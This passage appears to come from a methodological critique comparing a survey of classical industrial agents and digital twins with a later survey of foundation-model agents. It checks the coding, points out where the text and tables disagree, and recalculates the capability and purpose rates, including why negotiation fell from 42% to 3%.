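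They argue that more reports would hardly have changed the results, because 3,063 records is already a large number and the patterns are clear. This argument is reasonable for the large differences between agents and twins but weaker for the rates, since a filter that favours certain papers has the same effect however many records the search finds.

### One reviewer and an incomplete paper

One reviewer analysed most of the reports. All the reviewers worked through 15 together beforehand to align their judgements, and a second reviewer independently checked 10% of the included reports. Reinpold and colleagues say that disagreements were minor and uncommon, but they do not give a rate of agreement. They say most arose when a paper used different terms or only implied a capability, so the reviewer had to interpret it.

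Their own example shows how much interpretation the coding could involve. From a four-sentence passage about the decision-support system by Marks and co-authors, they credit the system with seven capabilities. Some are obvious, such as negotiation between different roles in the agent system. But they credit it with decision making because of a remark that suitable approaches exist in the field of multi-criteria decision making. They credit it with adaptability because the user's choice usually requires a change to the model of the machines, which is not the same as a system changing its own behaviour.

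Other codes are probably too strict, because the survey counted a capability as absent if a paper did not mention it. If 60% of agent systems negotiate, but 30% of the papers about those negotiating systems don't mention it, the survey would report 42%.

The coding seems to omit some capabilities. Reinpold and colleagues say that flexibility requires decision making, but at least seven of the 59 applications, including Merdan's and Khalgui's, are coded as having flexibility but not decision making. Adding decision making would raise Merdan's autonomy score from 46% to 58%.

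Generous readings of the papers raise the rates, while purposes and capabilities that go unreported lower them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the rates are not necessarily minimums.

### Slips in the published figures

Several statements in the text do not match the tables.

| Statement in the text | What the tables contain |
| --- | --- |
| There are 26 capabilities | The coding table has 24 codes. It merges reactivity with control of external systems and has no code for self-organisation |
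| 12 of 59 agent applications can learn, or 21% | 13 have the code for learning, or 22% (12 of 59 would be 20%) |
| Only agents have mobility | One digital twin also has the code for it |
| Fewer than 70% of twins use simulation | 71% |

The text also lists eight capabilities as typical of agents but then refers to "the seven". The journal version, which Reinpold and colleagues published in January 2024, still contains all of these statements.

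The purposes are harder to check because the coding table uses the abbreviation "Di" for both dispatching and diagnosis. "Di" appears in 14 of the agent rows, but the published percentages imply 16 for the two purposes together. The rows also contain ten entries for control and seven for monitoring, while the percentages imply nine and five. The counts for planning, scheduling and process optimisation match the percentages exactly.

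Another version of the coding table gives Merdan's system, the worked example, 40% for autonomy, which would be 12 points out of 30 instead of 12 out of 26 (46%). That version treats reactivity and control of external systems as separate capabilities, which can change the score by six percentage points even though the system is the same.

The errors in the rates are no more than three or four percentage points, so they do not alter the overall picture. However, anyone who uses the figures as a baseline should ignore small differences.

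### The same categories for foundation-model agents

Henkel and colleagues did their survey within the VDI/VDE committee on industrial agents, and two of them had also worked on the earlier one. They searched four databases on 8 September 2025 for publications from 2020 onwards. After removing duplicates, they had 2,341 records. A language model scored each title and abstract against the inclusion criteria, and the researchers checked a sample of the low-scoring records by hand. They read the full texts of the rest and kept 88 papers, 80 of them from 2024 or 2025.

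They also assessed how close each system was to everyday use. Of the 88 systems, 66 were at the stage of laboratory validation or demonstration, and only eight had got further. Reinpold and colleagues did not record maturity, so there is no equivalent figure for the classical agents.

All the classical agents came from automated production, but only 19 of the 88 newer papers covered that field. Of the rest, 34 dealt with operations and networks (such as power grids and cloud computing), 28 with engineering and design, and seven with logistics. No citation threshold excluded the newest work, and 20 of the 88 papers were preprints.

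The table shows how often each capability appeared. Most of the figures for classical agents follow from the differences that Henkel and colleagues report.

| Capability | Classical agents | Foundation-model agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiation | 42% | 3% |
| Synchronisation with the real system | 22% | 13% |
| Coordination | 67% | 68% |
| Interaction with people | 29% | 66% |
| Handling uncertainty | 7% | 42% |
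| Adaptability | 32% | 56% |
| Learning | 22% | 42% |
| Proactivity | 15% | 30% |
| Real-time capability | 15% | 31% |

The rise in interaction with people is unsurprising for software that understands ordinary language. It is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the earlier search excluded the word "human" and the later one included "human-machine interaction" as a search term.

Handling uncertainty rose almost as much. Henkel and colleagues take this to mean that foundation models let agents act on incomplete or ambiguous information. But a yes-or-no code does not show how well agents do this. Unstable and invented output was the second most frequently reported limitation in the same papers, with 33 mentions, after the difficulty of applying results beyond the test setting, with 44.

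The figure for real-time capability is the least reliable. Many papers called a system "real-time" without stating a response time, and Henkel and colleagues accepted the description. They warn that this may overstate the capability, and that the label sometimes fitted only one component, such as a sensor module. The cost and delay of running the models were mentioned 29 times as a limitation. These figures are not evidence that such an agent could stop a drill's feed in time.

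The table omits encapsulation because Henkel and colleagues marked it as present in all 88 systems by definition, though no paper discussed it. They reason that other components can reach a model only through its prompts and cannot see its internal state.

### Why negotiation almost disappeared

Only three of the 88 foundation-model systems negotiated, compared with 25 of the 59 classical ones (42%). This is the largest change in the comparison, and the mix of fields alone cannot explain it. Even if all three systems had come from the 19 production papers, the rate in those papers would have been only 16%.

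Henkel and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a change of purpose. They argue that classical agents negotiated in order to plan and schedule, whereas the newer ones mostly assist people. The coding table for the classical agents supports a link between purpose and negotiation. Of the 30 applications for planning or scheduling, 18 (60%) negotiated, compared with seven of the other 29 (24%).

In the newer survey, 15 of the 88 papers had planning as a purpose and 11 had scheduling. A paper can have both, so between 15 and 26 had at least one. If these systems had negotiated as often as classical agents with similar purposes, the overall rate of negotiation would have been between 30% and 35%. The change of purpose therefore explains less than a third of the fall from 42% to 3%. Most of the fall must have come from systems that do the same kind of work without negotiating.

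Henkel and colleagues' second explanation is that the newer systems often contain only a few agents and so have fewer opportunities to negotiate. This probably plays a part, but coordination was as common as before, so most of the systems still had to align their agents' actions. They seem to do so differently. Developers of foundation-model agents often give each agent a fixed role in a workflow or have one agent assign the tasks, as in the orchestrator design that Köhle and colleagues tested. Agents in such systems don't make each other offers, so reviewers have no negotiation to record.

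The broad definition of negotiation may also have widened the gap, because reviewers can recognise a contract net more easily than they can classify agents that exchange arguments in free text. The formal exchange of bids has probably become rare, more so than the settling of conflicts between agents.

The median sociability score was 55% for foundation-model agents, compared with 64% for classical ones. Negotiation alone counts for 27 percentage points of an application's sociability score. Foundation-model agents had higher medians for the other properties: autonomy and intelligence were each eight points higher, at 50% and 48%, and fidelity was 28%, compared with 17%.

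### Recalculating the purposes

The comparison of purposes has a more serious problem, because the percentages for the two groups measure different things. Henkel and colleagues report that planning fell from 35.6% to 6.5% and control from 15.3% to 10.0%.

The percentages for classical agents add up to about 105%, so they must be shares of the 59 applications, a few of which had two purposes. The percentages for foundation-model agents are shares of all the purposes assigned. Henkel and colleagues give that total as 230, although the individual counts add up to 229. Planning was assigned to 15 papers, which is 6.5% of the 230 purposes but 17% of the 88 papers.

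The last column below is a recalculation from the published counts and does not appear in the survey.

| Purpose | Classical agents, share of applications | Foundation-model agents, share of purposes (published) | Foundation-model agents, share of papers (recalculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 35.6% | 6.5% | 17.0% |
| Scheduling | 15.3% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| Dispatching | 13.6% | 4.3% | 11.4% |
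| Control | 15.3% | 10.0% | 26.1% |
| Diagnosis and fault management | 13.6% | 10.4% | 27.3% |
| Monitoring | 8.5% | 15.7% | 40.9% |
| Process optimisation | 3.4% | 16.1% | 42.0% |
| User assistance | 0% | 30.9% | 80.7% |
| Virtual commissioning | 0% | 0.9% | 2.3% |

Planning still falls, but by about half instead of four-fifths. Scheduling and dispatching hardly change, and with samples this small, the slight decreases could easily be due to chance. Control and diagnosis, which appeared to decline, become more common. Henkel and colleagues describe the number of control papers as comparable in the two surveys, but the newer survey has 23 and the older has 9 or 10.

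The recalculated column is also biased, because the two reviews counted purposes by different rules. The reviewers of classical agents gave a paper a second purpose only where its authors explicitly named one, while Henkel and colleagues marked every purpose for which they found evidence. Foundation-model papers averaged 2.6 purposes each, and classical papers 1.05. Some of this difference may be real, because a language model can be put to several uses more easily than a scheduling program can. Marking more purposes per paper raises the share of papers with almost any given purpose.

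One way to avoid this is to use shares of purposes for both groups. Planning then falls from 34% to 6.5%, and control from about 15% to 10%. This measure has the opposite bias, because each additional label reduces the shares of all the other purposes. For example, if the reviewers also label a control paper as user assistance, the share for control falls even though the system still controls the same machine.

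Planning declines on both measures, so that result is fairly reliable for the two samples as a whole, though it may still reflect their different fields. The share of the production group with planning as a purpose could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 15 planning papers came from that group, to 79%, if all of them did. The published totals do not show where in that range it falls. Control rises on one measure and falls on the other, so the evidence does not show whether it has become more or less common.

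User assistance rises on any measure, but the starting figure of zero is misleading. Reinpold and colleagues describe the system by Marks and co-authors as decision support, but their coding table lists the system's only purpose as planning. Under the later rules, it would almost certainly have counted as user assistance too. ProVis.Agent had been advising control-room staff in Bremen since well before 2011, which was too early for the survey to include it.

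Researchers could remove some of these differences without a new search by recoding the 59 classical reports under the later rules, marking every purpose, and comparing them only with the 19 newer papers on production. This would correct for the differences in labelling and field, but 19 papers would be enough to confirm only large changes.
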